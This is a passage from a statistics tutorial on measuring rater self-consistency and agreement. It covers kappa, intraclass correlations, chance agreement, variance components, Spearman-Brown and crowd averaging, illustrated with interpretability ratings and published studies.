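The added point changes every measure except the correlation and the consistency ICC. For this reason, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest computing the different versions of the ICC together. A consistency ICC clearly above the agreement ICC, such as 0.85 against 0.70, is a sign of a systematic shift.

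The within-rater standard deviation rises from 0.50 to 0.81 because the formula counts the shift as error. Bland and Altman warn against using repeated measurements to assess repeatability when the average difference is clearly not zero, because something other than random error must have changed between the two occasions. The researcher can report the shift separately and use s_d/√2 for the remaining scatter, which is 0.52 with or without the added point.

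On the ten similar features, the rater repeats 80% of the ratings, up from 50%, and the within-rater standard deviation is smaller, yet kappa, the correlation and the ICC all fall below zero. Kappa is negative because a rater who gives out nine 4s and one 3 at random in each session would match 82% of the time, which is more than the 80% observed. The ICC falls because it compares the variance between features with the rater's errors, and the ratings of these features barely vary. If a rater gives every feature a 4 in both sessions, exact agreement is perfect, but kappa and the ICC are undefined because both are zero divided by zero.

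The ICC measures both how steady a rater is and how well the ratings distinguish the particular items. It is therefore misleading as a measure of self-consistency when the items are similar, although the Wiley Encyclopedia of Clinical Trials (2008) describes it as valid for this purpose. Qin and colleagues advise that a low ICC may come from a sample with a narrow range of scores and not from the questionnaire. In a milder case, Bland and Altman split their breathing data at 500 litres per minute, and the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.88 in the lower part and 0.90 in the upper part, although the meters were no less accurate.

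ICCs are hard to compare between studies with different mixes of clear and confusing features. A low ICC still matters if the aim is to rank the features, because it means the ratings don't reliably distinguish them. Exact agreement and the within-rater standard deviation are more direct measures of whether a rater changes their mind.

### Chance agreement in forced choices

A forced choice between two options allows a simple calculation of chance agreement. Suppose a rater picks the left-hand photograph with probability p on every trial, whatever the photographs show, and each choice is independent of the others. The probability of picking left on both showings is p × p, and the probability of picking right on both is (1 − p) × (1 − p). The expected self-agreement is therefore

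p² + (1 − p)²

If the researcher swaps the two photographs on the repeat, the rater chooses the same photograph only by picking left once and right once, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The table gives both figures and the kappa of a rater who picks left at the same rate but matches on 80% of exact repeats.

| p | Expected agreement, exact repeats | Expected agreement, sides swapped | Kappa if observed agreement on exact repeats is 0.80 |
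|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.11 |

When repeated pairs keep the same left-right order, agreement of 80% is well above chance for a rater with no side preference, but slightly below chance for one who picks left 90% of the time. Chance agreement with the sides kept and chance agreement with the sides swapped always add up to 100%. If a random half of the repeats have the sides swapped, chance agreement is therefore 50% however often the rater picks left, and the researcher doesn't need to estimate that preference.

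The same formula applies when p is the probability of a correct answer. A rater who has a 75% chance of being right on every item, independently each time, will give matching answers on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of repeats. If some items are easier than others for this rater, the expected figure rises to

p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 × (variance of p across items)

where p̄ is the average probability of a correct answer. This explains the 75% match rate of a rater who knows half the answers and guesses the rest. That rater is also right 75% of the time on average, but p is 1 for half the items and 0.5 for the other half, so its variance of 0.0625 adds 12.5 percentage points.

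If a rater's two answers are independent given the item, the lowest self-agreement to expect at accuracy p̄ is p̄² + (1 − p̄)². Agreement close to this minimum suggests that the rater's mistakes fall on different items each time. Agreement far above it suggests that the mistakes are concentrated on certain items, either because the rater has a mistaken theory about those items or because the rater has to guess on them.

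### How uncertain the estimates are

If a rater's true self-agreement is a, and the m repeats are independent, the standard error of the estimate is √[a(1 − a)/m]. With a true self-agreement of 0.75, 18 repeats give a standard error of about 0.10, so most estimates fall between 0.55 and 0.95. With 180 repeats, the standard error is about 0.03, and most estimates fall between 0.69 and 0.81.

Eighteen repeats are often too few to distinguish a fairly consistent rater from someone who guesses on every trial. About 12% of guessers will match on at least 12 of the 18, while about 28% of raters with a true agreement of 0.75 will match on 12 or fewer. The formula is also unreliable when agreement is close to 0 or 1. If a rater matches on all 18, it gives a standard error of zero, but a rater with a true agreement of 0.85 would do this about once in 20 attempts.

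Repeats from the same rater are not independent evidence about raters in general, because a careful person tends to be careful on most items, while someone who is tired or has misunderstood the question will be erratic on many. Suppose five raters each see 36 repeats and match on 20, 25, 27, 29 and 34 of them. Overall agreement is 135/180 = 0.75, and the formula for independent repeats gives a standard error of 0.03. But the study sampled only five people, and their rates range from 0.56 to 0.94. A standard error based on the spread of the five rates is 0.06, twice as large.

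A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can take this into account if the researcher resamples whole raters:

1. Draw five raters at random from the five in the study, with replacement, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all 36 pairs of answers from each rater drawn. If a rater appears twice, include all of that rater's pairs twice.
3. Compute the overall agreement, or any other measure, from the resulting 180 pairs.
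4. Repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Drawing individual pairs from the pool of 180 would give the standard error of 0.03 again, because it treats the answers as if they came from 180 different people. Resampling by rater understates the standard error when there are very few raters, by about 5% on average with ten and by nearly 20% with three. If all the raters see the same repeated items, an unusually confusing item affects everyone, so a researcher who wants to generalise to new items should resample the items as well.

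A researcher with 180 repeats from a single rater can bootstrap over the items to estimate how precisely the study measured that rater, but can't learn from this how much other people would differ.

### What "moderate" and "good" mean

Researchers often describe a reliability figure with a word. Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They note that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability, and they recommend at least 30 varied items and three raters where possible. They also say that the label should describe the whole 95% confidence interval, not just the estimate. For the ten original features, the agreement ICC of 0.86 has an interval of about 0.52 to 0.96, so the correct label is "moderate to excellent", which accurately describes what ten features can show but is too vague to be much use.

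Other studies use different cut-offs. After the added point, the agreement ICC was 0.70, which is "moderate" on Koo and Li's scale. It would be "good" on the scale in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*, a review of clinical guidelines, and "substantial" on the scale in *Structural Validity and Reliability of a Tool for Clinical Rehabilitation Staff*, a test-retest study of a questionnaire.

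The labels also depend on which version of kappa we use. *Development and psychometric evaluation of an instrument measuring ambulance nurses’ adherence* interprets weighted kappa as fair from 0.21 to 0.4, substantial from 0.61 to 0.8 and almost perfect above 0.81. If we apply that scale to every version of kappa, the rater's self-consistency on the original ten features is fair without weights (0.37), substantial with linear weights (0.65) and almost perfect with quadratic weights (0.84).

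Bland and Altman suggest deciding before the study how large a difference would cause problems in practice. For interpretability ratings, that depends on how the researcher will use them. Suppose the researcher plans to keep every feature rated 4 or higher and discard the rest. The rater changed half of the ratings for the ten original features, but only feature 10, which dropped from 4 to 3, would get a different decision the second time.

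## How repeats separate momentary noise from lasting differences between raters

Comparing a rater's two answers to the same item shows how much that rater wavers. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the single error term of classical test theory by source and estimates the variance from each. Researchers can then compare this wavering with the other sources of variation in ratings.

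### The parts of a rating

For raters who score features on one or more occasions, the simplest useful model is

rating = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + momentary

The birdwatcher from the earlier example rated a feature for wading birds 5. Suppose the average rating across all raters and features is 3.0. Her rating then breaks down as follows.

| Part | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
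| Overall average | All raters, all features | 3.0 |
| Item | Raters in general find this feature slightly clearer than most | +0.1 |
| Rater | She is a little generous with every feature | +0.3 |
| Rater-by-item | She recognises herons where others see blurry shapes near water | +0.8 |
| Momentary | She is in a good mood, or has just seen a very confusing feature | +0.8 |

Without the momentary part, her rating would be 4.2, her long-run average. A strict rater has a negative rater part, such as −0.6, which lowers all of that rater's scores equally. This doesn't change how the rater ranks the features, but the rater-by-item part does.

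Differences between raters' average ratings are hard to interpret. As *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out, people with high average ratings may have a more favourable impression, or they may use the scale differently. Similarly, a rater who gives low scores may find most features confusing, or may understand them as well as other raters do but reserve 5s for features that seem perfectly clear.

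Momentary noise includes everything that changes between occasions. With two or more sessions, a researcher can divide it further. All raters may be stricter in the second session, one rater may be stricter that day, or a news story about herons may make a heron feature clearer to everyone. The remaining noise is specific to one rater, one feature and one occasion.

If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings:

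σ²(total) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(rater-by-item) + σ²(momentary)

### Level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein name these parts differently in *Noise* (2021), their book about unwanted variation in professional judgements such as prison sentences. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the book's terms to reviews of grant applications. Level noise is the tendency of some reviewers to give higher scores than others whatever the application. Pattern noise depends on the combination of reviewer and application, as when one reviewer is harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals. Occasion noise is variation between one reviewer's scores for the same application on different days.

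Level noise therefore corresponds to the rater part, and occasion noise to the momentary part. Pattern noise is less straightforward. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, gives the equation

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

and treats occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise. On this definition, pattern noise includes both the birdwatcher's lasting advantage with birds and her good mood today. A study can report a large amount of pattern noise without showing that raters hold firm personal views. The item part does not count as noise at all, because the differences between features are what the researcher wants to measure.

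### Two panels with the same disagreement

The table shows the variance of each part for two invented panels of raters, who score the same kind of features from 1 to 5.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rater | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rater-by-item | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Momentary | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| **Total** | **1.20** | **1.20** |
| Reliability of one rating | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same-rater test-retest reliability | 0.67 | 0.46 |

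In both panels, the reliability of one rating is the item variance divided by the total variance, or 0.30/1.20 = 0.25. Level noise is √0.20 = 0.45 points, and pattern noise, if it includes occasion noise, is √0.70 = 0.84 points. If each rater scores each feature once, every measure of agreement between raters will be about the same for the two panels.

When the same rater scores the same feature twice, the two ratings share the item, rater and rater-by-item parts. The test-retest reliability is therefore

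[σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(rater-by-item)] / σ²(total)

or 0.80/1.20 = 0.67 in Panel A and 0.55/1.20 = 0.46 in Panel B. These figures pool the pairs of ratings from all raters. Within one rater's data the rater part is constant, so it drops out, and the typical correlation between sessions is 0.60 in Panel A and 0.35 in Panel B.

In Panel A, lasting differences between raters account for just over half of the variance not due to the items (0.50 of 0.90), including 0.30 from differences in how raters see particular features. Panel B's raters have almost no lasting differences of this kind, and their disagreement comes mainly from momentary noise. Martinez, Funk and Todorov (2020), in *Quantifying idiosyncratic and shared contributions to judgment*, found a similar contrast with real raters. People's ratings of objects agreed well with their own earlier ratings but poorly with other people's,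 as in Panel A. Their ratings of complex patterns agreed poorly with both, which is closer to Panel B.

### Estimating the parts

A researcher can work out the four variances by comparing different pairs of ratings. In Panel A:

- Ratings of one feature by two different raters share only the item part, so their covariance is 0.30.
- Ratings of two different features by one rater share only the rater part, so their covariance is 0.20.
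- Two ratings of one feature by one rater have a covariance of 0.80. Subtracting 0.30 and 0.20 leaves 0.30 for the rater-by-item part.
- The total variance is 1.20. Subtracting 0.80 leaves 0.40 for the momentary part.

In practice, researchers usually fit a mixed model, which estimates all the variances together and can handle data in which raters repeat only some of the features. The data need one row per rating, with columns for the rater and the item. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model is

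`rating ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | rater) + (1 | item:rater)`

The terms in brackets give each item, rater and item-rater pair its own offset, and the program estimates the variance of each set of offsets. The remaining variance, listed as residual in the output, is the momentary noise. If the repeats come from separate sessions, the researcher can add terms for session, session-by-rater and session-by-item.

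Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) fitted this fuller model in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, then repeat all the ratings a week later. For the half of the participants who judged by their own taste, the variance divided as follows.

| Part | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
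| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Rater-by-item | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Session, session-by-rater and session-by-item | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Residual | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Most of the disagreement about artworks came from personal preferences that lasted at least a week. The session terms were tiny, but they can be larger in other studies. In *Increasing dependability of caregiver implementation fidelity estimates in early intervention*, which measured how faithfully caregivers carried out a programme, the interaction between person and occasion accounted for 42.2% of the error variance. Unlike a saved display of a feature, caregivers' behaviour can change from one occasion to the next.

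Unlike simpler calculations, a mixed model also avoids counting chance differences between raters' averages as level noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measured level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels, which includes these chance differences. If Panel A's raters all scored the same ten features, the variance of their averages would be 0.20 + 0.70/10 = 0.27, so level noise would appear to be 0.52 points instead of 0.45.

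Memory of earlier answers raises test-retest correlations and also distorts a mixed model's estimates, because it makes momentary noise look like a lasting difference between raters. Suppose raters in Panel B remember some of their answers, so that 0.20 of the momentary variance carries over to the second rating. The model will assign that 0.20 to the rater-by-item part, and its estimates will be 0.25 for rater-by-item variance and 0.45 for momentary variance, close to the true values for Panel A. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* suggests that the problem is small when people rate many things. Memory accounted for half of the measured variance when participants rated a single stimulus repeatedly, but changed it by only about 10% when they rated nine or more stimuli.

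### What one rating per item leaves mixed together

If no rater sees an item twice, the rater-by-item and momentary parts combine into a single residual, which would be 0.70 for both invented panels. Adding more raters or items makes the estimate of this residual more precise but does not separate its two parts. If each crowdworker rates only one feature, the rater part is mixed in too, because the researcher cannot tell a strict rater from someone who found that feature confusing.

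When raters judge each item only once, their lasting differences on particular items can't be separated from momentary noise, and this combined part is often the largest share of the variance. In *Modeling unit non-response and validity of online teaching evaluation in higher education*, 71.1% of the variance in students' ratings of lecturers was in a residual that combined rater-by-item effects with everything unexplained. Kejriwal and colleagues' data had the same limitation because each annotator gave at most one label per question, and they acknowledge that occasion noise is difficult to separate from other variation.

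Even very large studies have this problem. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and analysed how far each score was from the average for its application. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variance in these distances, and the residual for 55.2%. These are shares of the variance in disagreement, not in scores, so they can't be compared directly with the parts in the tables above. A further calculation also suggests that strictness mattered little, because removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Without repeated reviews, nobody can say how much of the remaining disagreement would have disappeared if the same reviewers had read the same applications again.

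### Testing whether personal departures recur

Researchers without repeated items can still look for lasting differences by checking whether a rater departs from the consensus in the same way on different items. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) reports such a split-half test. People read short scenarios, such as one describing a cause of anger, and rated each on 17 dimensions, including how pleasant, fair or effortful the situation would be. After quality checks, 41 participants remained, each of whom had received 30 scenarios. Agreement was modest, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.441 for the average of about 3.7 raters.

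The test had four steps:

1. For each rating, the researchers subtracted the average of the other participants who had rated the same scenario. This gave a departure on each of the 17 dimensions.
2. They split each participant's scenarios into two random halves and averaged the departures within each half.
3. They correlated the two resulting profiles, and averaged the correlation over 20 random splits.
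4. They repeated the calculation with the participants' identities shuffled, to see what correlation would arise by chance.

The correlation was 0.659, against −0.016 with shuffled identities. It stayed at 0.659 after the researchers removed each participant's average rating, and rose to 0.691 after they also removed differences in how widely participants spread their ratings. Participants therefore had personal tendencies beyond how they used the scale. For instance, one person might see most situations as more effortful than other people do.

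*Too Categorical to be Human* concludes that the variation between raters is largely structured and not noise, but the correlation does not show this. It compares averages over about 15 scenarios, in which much of the noise has cancelled out. If s is the variance of the recurring part of a departure and v is the variance of the part that changes from scenario to scenario, the expected correlation is

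r = s / (s + v/15)

With r = 0.659, v is almost eight times as large as s, so the recurring part makes up only about 11% of the variance of a single departure. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the consensus for each scenario came from only two or three other people, whose own noise adds to v. Even so, most of each departure could be either momentary noise or the rater's firm view of that scenario, and only repeating the scenario would show which.

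The test also can't distinguish a lasting tendency from a mood that persists throughout one sitting. An interpretability study would need several questions about each feature to use the test, or features that fall into groups such as animals, textures and text. The birdwatcher who rates one half of the bird features highly should then rate the other half highly too. With a single score per feature and no groups, each rater's profile is just one number, the average departure, and the test can only detect how strict each rater is.

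### Modelling ability and difficulty

Item-response models, which psychologists developed for examinations, are another partial substitute for repeats when answers are right or wrong. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, applied one to an experiment with 796 crowdworkers. In each of ten trials, participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each property of a listing, such as the number of bedrooms, mattered to the prediction.

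The probability of a correct answer was

Pr(correct) = logit⁻¹(person's ability + item's easiness + other factors)

where logit⁻¹(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The other factors included the explanation method, the participant's confidence and their education. If the terms add up to 0.85, the probability is 70%. The items varied more than the people did. The low end of the 95% interval for the standard deviation of item easiness was 0.59, and an item easier by that amount would raise the probability from 70% to 81%.

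The ability term corresponds to the rater part, and the easiness term to the item part. The model has no rater-by-item term, and it treats any variation that ability and easiness don't explain as chance. Suppose the model gives a participant a 70% probability of being right on each of ten equally easy items, and the participant gets seven right. The participant may know seven answers and hold firm but wrong theories about the other three, so that all ten answers would be the same on a repeat. Or the participant may have a fresh 70% chance every time, so that 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of answers would match on average. The item-response model fits both cases equally well. Dinu and colleagues state that they cannot infer the source of the variation between people, although they suspect it reflects prior knowledge and experience.

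The easiness term can also be interpreted in more than one way. Participants who saw random explanations were right 60.2% of the time in the version with more listing properties and 49.5% in the other. Dinu's team suggest that people may have picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which would have been correct for six of the ten items in one version and five in the other. Those items would then seem easy even if the explanation was useless.

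### What to do about each kind of disagreement

In Panel B, momentary noise accounts for 0.65 of the 0.90 variance not due to the items, so the researcher should find out why the same person rates the same item differently. Perhaps the instructions don't say what separates a 3 from a 4, or the session is too long. The instructions could define each point on the scale and give an example feature for each. Hesselberg and colleagues make similar recommendations for grant reviews, but they describe the evidence as thin, citing a Cochrane review of reviewer training that found only ten controlled trials and no clearly effective method. A researcher who rewrites the instructions should therefore repeat some items under the new version to check that momentary noise has fallen. More raters per feature would also reduce the noise in the average.

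In Panel A, a single average hides lasting differences between raters that may matter to people using the results. If the overall mean is 3.1 and a quarter of the raters are birdwatchers who give the wading-bird feature an average of 4.2, the others average about 2.7. Reporting the two groups separately is more informative, because few raters in either group would give the feature a 3.1. The researcher should define the groups by something other than the ratings, such as a short quiz about birds, preferably before collecting the data.

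Adding a group-by-item term to the mixed model shows whether the chosen groups explain the disagreement. If this term has a variance of 0.20 and the rater-by-item variance drops from 0.30 to 0.10, the groups account for most of the lasting differences between raters. If the rater-by-item variance stays near 0.30, those differences come from something other than the chosen groups.

Unclear instructions can produce lasting differences between raters as well as momentary noise. One rater may decide that "interpretable" means easy to name, while another decides that it means the example images look alike, and both can apply their own reading consistently for weeks. Asking raters afterwards how they understood the question would help to reveal this.

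Instructions that impose a common standard can reduce lasting differences between raters, but they sometimes increase momentary noise. Leder and colleagues told half of their participants to ignore their own taste and judge what other people would like. For artworks, the rater-by-item variance was lower in this group than among participants who used their own taste (0.97 compared with 1.34), but the residual variance was higher (0.79 compared with 0.65). The item variance was almost the same in both groups. This means that the instructed participants relied less on personal taste but did not agree any better on which artworks people like, perhaps because they had no clear idea of the general taste.

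Raters may agree more if they are asked a more concrete question. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, shared variance exceeded personal variance when people judged something directly observable, such as how masculine a face looked, but personal variance was larger when they judged trustworthiness. Raters might similarly agree more on whether a feature's example images all contain the same object than on whether the feature is interpretable. However, a feature that responds to a clear grammatical pattern or a texture would score badly on the object question, even if everyone understood it.

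## Why inconsistent raters can still give a stable average

A rater who changes half of their answers within a month tells us little about any one feature, but the average of a large group of such raters may hardly change in that time, because errors in opposite directions cancel. How much the errors cancel depends on their source.

### How errors shrink in an average

Suppose two raters score the same feature. Their errors, E₁ and E₂, have an expected value of zero and the same variance, σ²(E). The error of their average is (E₁ + E₂)/2, and its variance is

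[σ²(E) + σ²(E) + 2 × covariance of E₁ and E₂] / 4

If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero, which leaves σ²(E)/2. The same calculation for n raters gives σ²(E)/n. Panels A and B are the two invented panels whose raters disagree equally but for different reasons. In both, the variance not due to the items is 0.90, so a single rating is typically off by √0.90 = 0.95 points, but the average of twenty raters is typically off by √(0.90/20) = 0.21 points.

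The real differences between features don't shrink as the panel grows, so they make up a larger share of the variance:

reliability of the average = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(E)/n]

If r is the reliability of one rating, we can rewrite this as

reliability of the average = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Examiners use it to predict how lengthening a test would change its reliability. With r = 0.25, as in both panels, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.63, rising to 0.77 with ten raters, 0.87 with twenty and 0.94 with fifty.

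The formula assumes that errors average zero. For questions with a correct answer, Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, derive what happens when they don't:

expected squared error of the average = variance of one answer / n + bias²

The bias is the distance between the expected answer and the truth. If the variance is 0.90 and the bias is half a point, the average of twenty raters is typically off by 0.54 points and the average of a thousand by 0.50. If we define a feature's true score as the expected answer across raters, the bias is zero by definition, but whatever shifted the answers away from the truth still affects the ratings.

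### One rater asked twenty times

Asking one rater twenty times is much less useful than asking twenty raters once each. Repetition divides the variance from momentary noise by twenty but doesn't reduce the rater's lasting personal differences. The table shows the reliability of the resulting averages.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty raters, one answer each | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One rater, twenty answers | 0.37 | 0.52 |
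| One rater, unlimited answers | 0.38 | 0.55 |

For example, the calculation for one rater in Panel A is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40/20) = 0.37. The figures apply when different features go to different raters, so a feature can score badly because it went to a strict rater. If one rater scores every feature, strictness doesn't affect the ranking, and twenty answers per feature give 0.48 in Panel A and 0.78 in Panel B.

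The Spearman-Brown formula is misleading here if the researcher enters a single rater's test-retest reliability. For Panel A, that reliability is 0.67, and the formula predicts 0.98 for the average of twenty answers. This figure correctly describes how well the average reflects one rater's settled opinion, but not how well it reflects what raters in general would say.

Psychologists have studied the same question using guesses about facts. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants then had to give a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 611 students. The table gives the average squared error of the guesses, in squared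 percentage points.

| | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row, the average is more accurate than either guess, so part of each person's error was momentary. Vul and Pashler found a larger benefit after three weeks, perhaps because people had forgotten their first guess, so their second was more independent. The replication did not find this larger benefit when the average was compared with the first guess. Both experiments probably overstate how much people would vary if they were free to repeat their first guess, because the instructions required a different second guess.

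The gain from averaging one person's guesses is small compared with asking someone else. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million guesses from Dutch casino visitors, who competed to estimate the number of objects in a large container. If σ² is the variance of a person's momentary noise and τ² the variance of lasting differences between people, unlimited guesses by one person are worth the same as one guess each from

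1 + σ²/τ²

people. In the casino data, this came to about 1.5 people once the order of the guesses was randomised to remove learning. Rauhut and Lorenz estimated 1.28 from a laboratory experiment in which 144 people took part.

The same formula gives 1 + 0.40/0.50 = 1.8 people for Panel A and 1 + 0.65/0.25 = 3.6 for Panel B. The casino visitors therefore resembled Panel A, with lasting differences about twice as large as the noise. Their views may have been even more stable than this suggests, because a contestant who enters several guesses has a reason to spread them out.

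### Majority votes

If raters answer yes or no, the majority answer takes the place of the average. Suppose each of n raters independently has a probability p of being right, with n odd. The probability that the majority is right is

sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. With 25 raters and p = 0.6, the majority is right about 85% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument in 1785 to show that a large jury can be more reliable than its members.

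When p is below one half, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With p = 0.4, the majority of 25 raters is wrong about 85% of the time.

This can happen even when raters' average accuracy across items is good. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the features and 30% of the time on the other half, where the example images suggest the wrong pattern. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall. The majority of 25 raters is almost always right on the clear features but right on only about 2% of the misleading ones, so the panel is right about 51% of the time overall, less often than a single rater. Its mistakes are also repeatable, because a new panel of 25 would choose the same wrong answer on about 97% of the misleading features.

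*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) shows how voting works when the same people repeat their judgements. In one session, 113 participants judged three times whether each of 80 pairs of face photographs showed the same person. Average accuracy hardly changed between rounds (81.8%, 81.0% and 80.8%), even though participants were right on partly different pairs each time and got only 65.5% of the pairs right in all three rounds.

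Participants were more likely to get a pair right two times out of three than only one, so combining their answers helped. Averaging one person's three answers, given on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", raised accuracy to 84.0%. Averaging one answer from each of three people raised it to 88.5%. The results were almost the same for another group that had a longer gap of a week between rounds.

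### Two panels judging the same captions

In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019) tested whether a new panel would give computer-generated image captions the same average ratings. Volunteers saw an image with a caption and answered yes or no to the question "Is this a good caption for the image?", or skipped it. Each caption's score was the proportion of yes votes among eight to ten answers, rounded to the nearest eighth.

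Levinboim and colleagues had 509 captions scored twice, four weeks apart. Different volunteers scored each round, though the platform guaranteed this only roughly. The average difference between the two scores was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.212, and 85% of the pairs were within 0.25 of each other. They conclude that averaging eight to ten votes gives consistent and reproducible scores for individual captions.

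To judge that conclusion, we need to know how far two panels would differ by chance. If a caption has a probability p of getting a yes from each volunteer, the score from ten independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/10. The difference between two such scores has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is

√[2p(1 − p)/10]

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.22, and falls to 0.18 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, so independent voting alone could account for nearly all of the observed 0.212.

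However, these figures are only weak evidence about individual captions. By the same calculation, if every volunteer flipped a coin for every caption, the difference between two panels of ten would average zero after rounding, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and 79% of the pairs of scores would be within 0.25. The real panels did only slightly better. The captions do seem to differ in quality, since the published examples score from 0.125 to 1, and coin flips would rarely produce such extreme scores. But two panels gave the same caption for the same image, "people walking along the beach", scores of 0.25 and 0.5.

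The reliability of the scores depends on how much they vary across the 509 captions, which Levinboim and colleagues don't report for this test. Half the variance of the differences, or 0.0225, is the error variance of one panel's score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across captions, reliability is 1 − 0.0225/0.09 = 0.75, but it falls to 0.44 if the standard deviation is 0.20.

The average over all 509 captions is far more stable. It differed by 0.015 between rounds, with a standard error of 0.212/√509 = 0.009, so there is no clear sign that the volunteers as a group became stricter or more generous. These figures don't show whether individual volunteers would repeat their own votes.

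### The same dispute in opinion research

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether averaging people's inconsistent answers gives a meaningful result. In 1964, Philip Converse published an analysis of surveys that had asked the same Americans about political issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews, yet answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If people were gradually changing their minds, the match should have worsened with time. Converse concluded that, on some issues, much of the public had no real opinion and answered almost at random.

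Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people hold fairly stable opinions, but vague questions add measurement error to each answer. If two surveys correlate at 0.4 and the reliability of the question is 0.5, the underlying opinions correlate at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The lack of further decline over four years also fits this account, because momentary error lowers the correlation between any two interviews by the same factor, however far apart they are.

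Survey correlations alone therefore can't settle whether a changing answer comes from a poor question or from a person with no opinion. Freeder, Lenz and Turney looked for other evidence in decades of American and British surveys, and found that people held stable views mainly when they knew which positions go together ideologically and agreed with their own party. This supports Converse, since a badly worded question should produce errors among people with and without this knowledge.

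Both sides can accept that averages are steadier than individual answers. Page and Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992) used surveys from the 1930s to 1990 to argue that collective opinion is coherent even though individual opinions fluctuate. Random errors cancel across thousands of respondents, and many real changes of mind offset one another.

Scott Althaus and Bryan Caplan objected that averaging doesn't remove shared errors. Althaus argued in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) that people who know little about politics often lean the same way, so their answers shift the total instead of cancelling. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan compared the public's beliefs about the economy with those of economists and found systematic differences, such as a more negative view of foreign trade. Economists may not be a fair standard, but the statistical point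 doesn't depend on that. A stable average shows that errors are either small or repeatable, and outside evidence is needed to tell which.

Random answers to a yes-or-no question also pull the average toward 50%. Suppose 80% of raters who understand a feature call it interpretable, and 40% say the same of another feature. If half of the panel flips coins instead, the results will be 65% and 45%. The order is still correct, but the gap has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20. A larger panel would measure the 20-point gap more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the gap back to 40.

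### What cancellation depends on

An average settles on a meaningful score only if raters' errors are independent and don't tend in the same direction. The scale must also leave room for errors in both directions, and raters must understand the question the same way.

Errors are not independent when something affects several raters at once. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

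[σ²(E)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between raters' errors is only 0.1, twenty raters are equivalent to 20/2.9 = 6.9 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most ten. Example images can easily cause such a correlation. If every rater sees only bicycles as examples of a feature that detects wheels, many raters will make the same mistake about it. Showing different raters different images makes their errors more independent, so adding raters helps again.

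Raters can also make errors in the same direction without influencing one another. Carragher and Hancock's participants answered "same" more often as the session went on. Their accuracy on photographs of different people fell from 78.7% in the first round to 69.5% in the third, while accuracy on photographs of the same person rose from 85.0% to 92.2%. The drift barely affected overall accuracy because the two changes nearly offset each other. Adding participants to the third round would not have removed it. In interpretability studies, an explanation that looks convincing but is wrong could likewise mislead most raters.

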